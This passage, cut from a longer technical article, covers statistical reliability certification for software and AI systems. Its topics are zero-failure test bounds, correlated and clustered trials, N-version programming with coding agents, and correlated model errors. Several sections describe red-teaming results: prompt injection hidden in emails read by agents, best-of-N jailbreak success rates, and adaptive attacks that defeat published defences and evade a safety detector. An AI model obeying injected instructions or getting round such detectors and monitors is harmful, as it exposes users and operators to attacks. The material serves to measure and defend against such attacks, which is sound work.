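| 75% | 2,050 | 3,883 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |

The zero-failure rule, which uses no prior evidence, takes 2,995 failure-free tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and 4,603 with 99% confidence. A starting belief of 90% saves a good deal of that testing, while one of 50% saves none. Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore support acceptance if the certifier can defend the starting belief, but it makes a test only several times shorter.

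*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists other kinds of starting evidence that researchers have used, including some confidence that the software has no faults and evidence that a system is no more likely to fail in a new setting than in an old one. The method can also drop the assumption that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic, and derives bounds that don't rely on independence.

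The least favourable prior depends on the prediction being made. Suppose a certifier is 90% sure that a program is perfect, and it then passes 3,000 trials. For predicting the next trial, the least favourable prior assigns the remaining 10% to a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, and the chance of a failure is at most 1.3 in 100,000. For predicting the next billion trials, it assigns the 10% to a rate such as one in a million, low enough for the program to pass the test but high enough for it to fail later. The certifier can then guarantee only about a 90% chance of a billion trials without failure, the same as before the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases of this kind for predictions of failure-free operation.

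Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have applied a related approach, imprecise probability, to language models. It also uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Confidence in perfection, however, is hard to justify for a sampled model. Nazeri and colleagues note that the probability of a harmful reply is rarely exactly zero, even after safety training. When Angell and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. When they took a single greedy answer to each request, the figure was 1.6%.

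### Adding a simple part that may be perfect

A certifier can more plausibly claim perfection for a small conventional program that guards the model. Littlewood describes a safety system with a complex main channel and a simple backup. If the backup is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, the certifier assumes the worst, that it fails whenever the main channel does. Provided that a flaw in the backup does not make the main channel more likely to fail,

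probability that the system fails ≤ probability that the main channel fails × probability that the backup is imperfect

If the main channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, multiplying the two gives one in a million.

For instance, a language model might suggest settings for a drug pump while a short program blocks any rate above a fixed maximum. About 30,000 trials in which the model never exceeds the maximum would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on how often it does. If a formal proof makes engineers 99% sure that the blocking program works, they can claim that the chance of an excessive rate reaching the pump is at most one in a million. Showing this directly would take three million trials without a failure.

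The 99% is still a judgement. Proofs can contain errors, and Littlewood points out that a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, as it would be if somebody mistyped the maximum rate. The figure of one in a million also averages over the engineers' doubt about the blocking program. If the program is flawed, the real rate may be 1 in 10,000 for as long as the pump is in use. And the argument covers only overdoses above the maximum. The program wouldn't block a dangerously low dose, so the claim for that failure has to rest on trials of the model alone.

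## Testing under correlated inputs and adaptive adversaries

The zero-failure rule assumes that testers draw each input independently from the operational profile, that inputs in service follow the same profile, and that nobody chooses inputs to cause failures. Any one assumption can be false while the others hold. Test inputs may resemble each other, so even a large test provides little evidence. Inputs in service may arrive in clusters or change over time, so failures come in bursts or become more common. Some people search for inputs that cause failures, and the average failure rate doesn't measure how often they will succeed.

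### Three thousand trials from thirty templates

Suppose a tester writes 30 templates for billing questions, such as "Why was I charged [amount] on [date]?", and fills in each one 100 different ways. All 3,000 prompts pass. If they were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. But if the system treats every version of a template alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%.

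The arithmetic is the same as for repeats of one input, with templates in place of inputs. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 275 independent trials, and at 0.5 they count as 59. A test without failures gives no evidence about the correlation, so the tester can safely claim only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, mentions "pseudoreplication", the ecologist Hurlbert's term for mistakenly treating correlated results as independent.

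*GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others showing that whether the correction is needed depends on how the inputs were sampled, not just on whether their results are correlated. As with a fixed test set, no correction is needed if the system will only ever receive these 30 templates, equally often. The bound is then 0.1%, provided the tester fills in the blanks the way users do.

Published benchmarks also contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect for Anthropic's models on two reading tests with several questions per passage (DROP and RACE-H) and on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages. The last column follows from Miller's figures:

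| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Correct standard error ÷ naive one | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives less information. To get the correct standard error, Miller in effect adds up each group's deviations from the overall average, squares each total, sums the squares, divides by the square of the number of questions and takes the square root. Deviations within a group mostly cancel if the results are unrelated, but they add up if the whole group tends to pass or fail together.

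This method needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, so 30 templates would be too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals fail on small test sets, and favours a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also models each group separately. Because its model assumes questions are equally redundant in every group, the paper suggests checking the result against Miller's formula on held-out data.

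Another option is the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups using the method described earlier for repeats. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides it. If the test had no failures, the bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero, so for rare failures the Clopper–Pearson method on one trial per group is again safer.

The best remedy is to collect more groups before testing. The same 3,000 calls support a bound of 1.0% if they come from 300 templates filled in ten times each, and 0.1% if they come from 3,000 templates filled in once. A tester who works from logs should randomly draw customers or documents instead of single lines. The templates may also form groups. If three people wrote all 3,000, they may all have overlooked the same kind of question, and no calculation on the results will reveal that.

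### Requests that arrive in clusters

Clustered requests in service have a different effect. Suppose System B, which always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, receives a million requests. These could be a million separate random draws from the profile, or 1,000 randomly drawn prompts sent 1,000 times each, perhaps because many customers ask about the same outage.

| | Expected failures | Standard deviation, all requests different | Standard deviation, 1,000 prompts sent 1,000 times each |
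|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| System B | 10,000 | 100 | 3,150 |

In the clustered case, the number of bad prompts among the 1,000 averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3.15, and each bad prompt causes 1,000 failures. System A fails at random on every input, so clustering doesn't affect it.

An operator with enough staff to correct 11,000 failures would almost never run out of capacity if the requests all differed, but would run out about 30% of the time with clustered requests to System B. The certified average would still be right, but it doesn't limit the number of failures in a week. An operator who needs that limit has to write a separate claim and test it with inputs clustered as they are in service.

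Retries also create clusters. Suppose users try up to three more times after a failure. On System B, out of every 100 users, 99 make one successful call and one makes four calls that all fail. The failure rate per call is then 4/103, or 3.9%, although only 1% of users have a problem. On System A, the rate per call stays at 1% because a retry nearly always works. A tester who samples calls from System B's logs will overestimate the share of users affected unless they count each request and its retries as one trial.

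Requests can also fail together because they share context. If an assistant looks up answers in a company's documents, one outdated page can cause errors in thousands of unrelated conversations. Three thousand trials with one version of the documents still provide a sample of only one version. If staff rewrite the documents every week, the tester needs to either test many weekly versions or limit the claim to the version tested.

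### Drift in the operational profile

The operational profile also changes over time, as new customers arrive or existing ones find new uses. Such changes would leave System A's failure rate at 1%, but System B's would triple if its bad inputs grew from 1% to 3% of use, even with no change to the system. Data from a trial with real users help match the test to actual use, but, as Jones and colleagues note, they don't cover later changes.

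A certificate can allow for some drift if the tester sets a separate bound for each category of input. Suppose ordinary billing questions make up 90% of use and disputes 10%. The tester runs 3,688 clean trials on ordinary questions and 368 on disputes, which gives upper bounds of 0.1% and 1% that both hold with at least 95% confidence. The bound on the average failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

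If disputes later grow to 40% of use, the operator can recalculate with the new shares and get 0.46% without running more trials. This works only while the inputs within each category stay the same. A new category has to count as failing every time until somebody tests it.

### Whole sessions as trials

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one, so failures in one conversation are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of replies fail and every conversation has 20 replies. If the failures all fall in conversations that fail at every turn, 1% of conversations contain a failure. If each failure falls in a different conversation, 20% do. A failure rate per reply therefore can't support a precise claim about conversations, so the tester has to run whole conversations and count each as one trial. For a limit of 1 in 100, the tester needs 299 conversations without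 a failure.

Single prompts can also miss failures that appear later in a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on election integrity. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 single prompts that broke the company's rules, but appropriately in only 90% (±5 points) of multi-turn tests. If each reply had failed independently at the single-prompt rate, a conversation would have needed about 32 replies to have a 10% chance of failure. The comparison is rough because the multi-turn tests were adversarial and had a different standard for passing.

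Replaying recorded conversations is a poor substitute for running new ones, because the recorded user was responding to an earlier version of the system. A new version might have said something that led the conversation elsewhere. Testers need people or a simulated user that can react to what the system says. If they use a simulated user, they also have to show that it behaves like real users.

For systems that run continuously, the trial is a whole run between resets, as with the operating system discussed earlier. Such runs can be short. Ladkin's example is some nuclear protection systems, which take readings briefly, act if necessary, and return to their initial state before the next demand. Separate demands are then independent even though the software uses memory within each one. Engineers must identify every demand that arrives before the software has returned to its initial state and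 exclude it from the statistics.

A reset may not clear everything. Ladkin retells a story about the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator. Somebody set that memory to zero to tidy up, and the generator stopped working properly. An AI agent can likewise keep saved files or cached answers after its conversation is cleared, so testers should check what remains after a reset.

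### An average says nothing about the worst input

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from the operational profile. System B's average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of its bad inputs can make it fail every time.

A limit on the average does put a limit on each input, but usually a useless one. An input that makes up a share w(x) of use contributes w(x) · p(x) to the average, so if the average is at most L,

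p(x) ≤ L / w(x)

With L at 0.1%, a prompt that makes up 1% of use can fail at most 10% of the time. For a prompt that makes up a millionth of use, the calculated limit is 1,000, which is above 1, so the prompt could fail every time. An attacker's prompts are almost always this rare.

Attackers can also repeat a prompt. If p(x) is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in ten attempts, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in about 3,000. An attacker may need only one success, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions.

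### Success rates and the number of attempts

Most attackers also vary their wording, and some harmful requests are easier to get past a model than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how the share of requests with at least one success grows with the number of attempts. They assume that the chance of success per attempt follows a beta distribution across requests, with parameters α and β. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that still resist then shrinks in proportion to N to the power −α. If a tester has measured the success rate after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

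success after N ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 90% should succeed within 1,000.

The test used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two graders. Forecasts of attack success within 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12 points and never too high, because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail. But the first method's forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, by up to six points, so a certifier can't use them as upper bounds.

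The number of attempts can change which attack looks most dangerous. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, with the same model and grader, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other method.

Recent models vary widely. Anthropic reports results for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan tested the agents on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from earlier public competitions:

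| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the best had a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. The Claude figures rise a little more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. At 0.6% per attempt, Fable 5 would have reached 8.6% after 15 attempts.

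The difference is much larger in figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a test where the agent operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If every attempt on every target had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Additional safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a result for one way of using a model can't be carried over to another.

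### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Gray Swan's list of attacks was fixed before the test, but a real attacker can study how a system responds and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. A contest with over 500 human entrants also produced successful attacks in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks always failed.

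Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers large computing resources. Their results show that a fixed test can be badly misleading, but not how often an attacker with limited resources would succeed.

Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack on each of several defences and averaged the results. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found no rise for Progent, a defence that works outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. The adaptive attack was a single hand-made one, and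 the paper calls the contrast with other defences suggestive, not conclusive. Still, a check outside the model is plausibly harder to manipulate than the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* gives the clearest evidence of how much depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained two automated attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios, the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Each had 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success:

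| Model, with reasoning switched on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so a buyer who relied on the first test alone would have regretted the choice. The results also depend on whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario. The extra safeguards cut the attacker's success rate per attempt on Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

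Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had many attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, so the figures are results of a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in service. They also cover the whole product, including an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5.1's safety filters intervene. Without the extra safeguards, every success by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, so results for Fable 5.1 alone would have excluded all of those successes.

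### Claims about a specified attacker

No test can certify that a system resists every attacker. A tester can certify a success rate for a specified one, much as safe manufacturers state how many minutes a safe withstands a given set of tools. Such a claim has to specify:

- **the attackers**, such as a named version of an attack program, or people drawn at random from a stated group;
- **the method and access**, including whether they can see the model's weights or only its replies;
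- **the budget**, in attempts, hours or computing time;
- **the goals**, such as a list of harmful requests or the kinds of scenario to attack;
- **the grader**, and what it counts as a success.

A certifier should fix the grader's settings in advance, because randomness in the grader can change an attack's measured success rate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, graded the same attacks repeatedly with a model whose verdicts were partly random. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the grader's temperature at zero, the rates didn't fall at all, so the drop came from the grader. Results also varied by up to 50 points between repetitions of one attack, though on a set of only ten prompts. Requiring the attack itself to succeed repeatedly would be unwise, because an attacker may need only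 one success.

The trial is a whole *campaign*, meaning everything that one attacker does towards one goal within the budget. To support a claim that at most 1% of campaigns succeed, the zero-failure rule requires 299 campaigns without a success, or 59,800 attempts at 200 attempts per campaign. A 5% limit requires 59 campaigns, which is more realistic when the attackers are people.

Campaigns can form clusters like any other trials. If 20 testers run 15 campaigns each and all 300 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.0% if the campaigns are independent. But the same person tends to try the same ideas, so for a claim about attackers in general, it is safer to count only 20 trials, which gives a bound of 13.9%. In Anthropic's browser test, none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with the strongest safeguards on, which would give a bound of 0.27% for independent trials. But the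 test had only 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, so the safe bound for similar scenarios is 2.7%. Without those safeguards, 29 attempts had succeeded, all in ten of the scenarios. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, so neither bound covers attacks designed for Fable 5.1.

Some developers already limit their claims to cases without adaptive attackers. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector for unsafe inputs. When an attacker with full access adapted to the detector, the attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests on one model and 94% on another, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper therefore claims only that the detector finds new unsafe inputs from people who are not trying to evade it. Jones and colleagues likewise assume in their forecasts that attackers don't adapt, and RoMA's certificates don't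 cover adversaries at all. A buyer can use such results to assess accidental failures but needs other evidence about attacks.

Even a well-specified claim may understate the danger to a public service, because attackers share what they find. Suppose that 1% of campaigns succeed and 1,000 people each run one independently. We would expect ten successes, and the chance that nobody succeeds is about 1 in 23,000. For harms where a single success is enough, the operator therefore has to assume that somebody will succeed. The certified rate of 1% also describes only attackers who work alone. If one of the ten successful attackers posts the method online, the other 990 people can copy it, and the success rate may quickly rise to nearly 100%.

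### Attackers who improve after certification

A certificate covers only the attackers tested, and no confidence level accounts for better ones. In the Opus 5 results, the figure for the same model in the same scenarios rose from 2.7% to 90.9% when the attacker improved. Operators can use rate limits, monitoring and expiry dates, each of which solves part of the problem.

A rate limit makes the budget in the claim enforceable. If the best available prompt works once in 1,000 attempts and each account may make ten attempts a day, an attacker with one account has a 1% chance of success per day and a 26% chance in 30 days. With 100 accounts, the chance is 63% on the first day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the operator controls new accounts. A rate limit also does little against prompt injection. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes,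 so each attempt reaches a different user's agent and no single account looks unusual.

Monitoring can stop an attacker before the budget runs out. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the operator detects each failed attempt with probability c and then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is

p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is about 9%, however many attempts they are willing to make. Raising c to 10% lowers it to 1%. Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. The formula assumes that a better attack is as easy to detect as an old one, but attackers who adapt will also try to avoid detection. The detector that missed every adapted attack shows how far c can fall. A blocked attacker can also start again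 by opening a new account.

An expiry date limits how long a buyer relies on a test that used an outdated attacker. The model itself may also be replaced soon. Anthropic published the results for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor ten weeks later. To renew a certificate, the tester should use the strongest attacker available then, since repeating the original attack would only show that the system still resists something its developer has had months to study. If someone demonstrates a better attack before the expiry date, the operator should withdraw the claim at once.

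## Measuring whether different programs and models fail together

When one system isn't reliable enough, an operator can run several and compare their outputs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N conventional programs from one specification, every program processes each input, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers have also used pairs of programs in real systems. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs gave different results. Language models make extra versions much cheaper, because an operator can ask several models to write the program or answer the question.

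If three programs each fail with probability p, independently of one another, a majority vote fails when at least two of them do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. Independence would also reduce the testing needed. Supporting a limit of 3 in a million directly takes a million trials without a failure, but supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of three programs takes only about 9,000 failure-free trials in total. Butler and Finelli warn that the calculation is meaningless if the programs don't fail independently.

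### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and computes 241 yes-or-no results, including whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

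Six programs never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was 702 failures per program. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. Every fault that programs had in common appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain these faults.

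Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

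Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a vote of three programs failed 37 times in a million on average, 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. A vote of all 27 would never have failed, since no input made more than eight of them fail. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and said explicitly that they were not concluding that N-version programming doesn't work.

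### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming by the experiment's students casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment with six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

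Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Two different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates for its six programs, so nobody could tell whether they failed independently. The students' programs were also good ones, failing on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. (Knight and Leveson concede that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.)

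Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a larger experiment led by NASA, whose team included one of their critics. It tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. These programs didn't fail independently either, although voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. The result largely settles the narrow question of independence in Knight and Leveson's favour. How much voting helps on other problems remained open, as they had said from the start.

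One critic objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong answers match, because three different answers would reveal that something had gone wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it needs to has also failed. The right definition of failure depends on whether the system can safely stop, as a railway can by turning its signals red but an aircraft in flight cannot. Anyone who reports a failure rate for a group of models therefore has to specify whether a missing majority counts as a failure.

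### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before the experiment appeared in print, showed why using separate teams is not enough to make their programs fail independently. Let θ(x), the *difficulty* of input x, be the share of all the people who might have been hired to write the program whose version would fail on x.

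If two programmers are picked at random and work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ(x)² = (mean of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so separately written programs otherwise fail together more often than that, even if no programmer copied another.

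The failure patterns of Systems A and B show how much this matters if we apply them to difficulty. In all three rows below, the average program fails 1% of the time:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Two programs both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programmers (like System A) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2% of inputs defeat half of programmers, the rest nobody | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
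| 1% of inputs defeat every programmer, the rest nobody (like System B) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the middle row, voting does not help even though the programs often disagree on the hard inputs. On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, a vote of three fails more often than a single program.

Knight and Leveson's data fit this account. Averaged over all pairs, two of their programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million. The squared mean accounts for only 0.5 of these, so the variance accounts for the other 12.5. Yet the correlation between two programs' failures was only about 0.018. With an average failure rate r and a correlation ρ, the chance that a second program fails when the first has failed is

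r + ρ(1 − r)

For the students' programs, this is about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% if failures were independent. The formula also shows that, however small r becomes, both programs fail together at least ρ times as often as a single program fails. With a correlation of 0.018, adding a second program can therefore reduce failures by a factor of at most about 55.

### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

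Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the programmers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and the same derivation gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ₁(x) × mean of θ₂(x) + covariance of θ₁(x) and θ₂(x)

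Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For example, suppose half of all inputs are numerical and half are verbal. One method fails on 2% of the numerical inputs and never on the verbal ones, and the other does the reverse. Each fails 1% of the time overall, but they never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 10,000 on average.

Littlewood and Miller showed that programs can in theory fail together less often than independent programs would. They also argue that deliberately making different development decisions is likely to lead to different behaviour. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes this "forced diversity" from natural diversity, in which teams are left to work separately. But for systems that need two out of three programs to be right, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing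 the best mix of methods without assumptions that nobody can check in practice. A buyer who knows that two models use different methods still needs a measurement of the covariance.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. These 48 then ran on a million random inputs. In the table, the students' average for a vote of three and both independence figures for such votes follow from the published failure counts:

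| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' on average, but votes among three of the agents' programs failed more often than votes among three of the students'. Voting reduced the students' failures 19-fold and the agents' threefold. That gap is large, although the counts aren't strictly comparable because the two experiments generated their inputs differently.

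The usual test of independence counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or 18, so it misses how many programs fail together. By that test the agents look better than the students, since their joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number and the students' were ten times. But the published figures imply that 18 of the 48 agent-written programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on nothing else. A majority vote among three programs fails on all 419 inputs if at least two of the three are among those 18, while nearly every other group of three never fails.

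Most of these failures come from the same geometric error. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. This error appeared in programs in all three languages and in those written by several of the agents. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

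Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They report that 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But much of the fall in average failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three, comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the averages would be about 173 and 123. Voting protects a buyer who might otherwise pick that program, but testing a few hundred more inputs would probably have exposed it too.

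### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

A single programming problem can't show what is typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times per combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

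Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of failures two programs share with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number is F₁F₂/T, so two programs that each fail six of 30 tests would share 1.2 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. They conclude that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases, but part of the difference may be due to the number of tests. Each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests, and their score rises with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same.

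They also measure how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

effectiveness = (vote − average member) / (vote if independent − average member)

Each term is the share of problems on which a program, or a vote, passes every test. The average program passed every test on 88% of problems, a vote of three on 90% and a vote of five on 91%. The effectiveness depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

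| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt made little difference, so giving one model several "personalities" probably doesn't add much protection. Repeated programs from one model achieved only about a quarter of the gain that would have been possible if their failures were independent.

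Some pairs of models did better. Votes that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination of models passed more problems than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a success rate of 0.98. The best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged. A new input that exposes this flaw could make most of the programs fail at once, even though an operator might take the 16 patterns as a sign of diversity.

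Contest problems have clear specifications and a single correct answer, which Nogueira and colleagues consider the best case for independence. But they chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and did not test the largest models available. The 0.44 figure shows that a vote can fall far short of what independent failures would give, but an operator can't use it to predict the gain on a different task.

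### Models that give the same wrong answer

When models answer questions directly, it also matters whether their wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this on two collections of multiple-choice results. The first covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

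Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. An operator who replaces three mediocre models with three excellent ones will see fewer errors, but all three models may share a larger proportion of those errors. However, some questions have tempting wrong options or a faulty answer key. The best models make few other mistakes, so such questions could account for much of their agreement on wrong answers.

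Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show what this does to a vote. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law:

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
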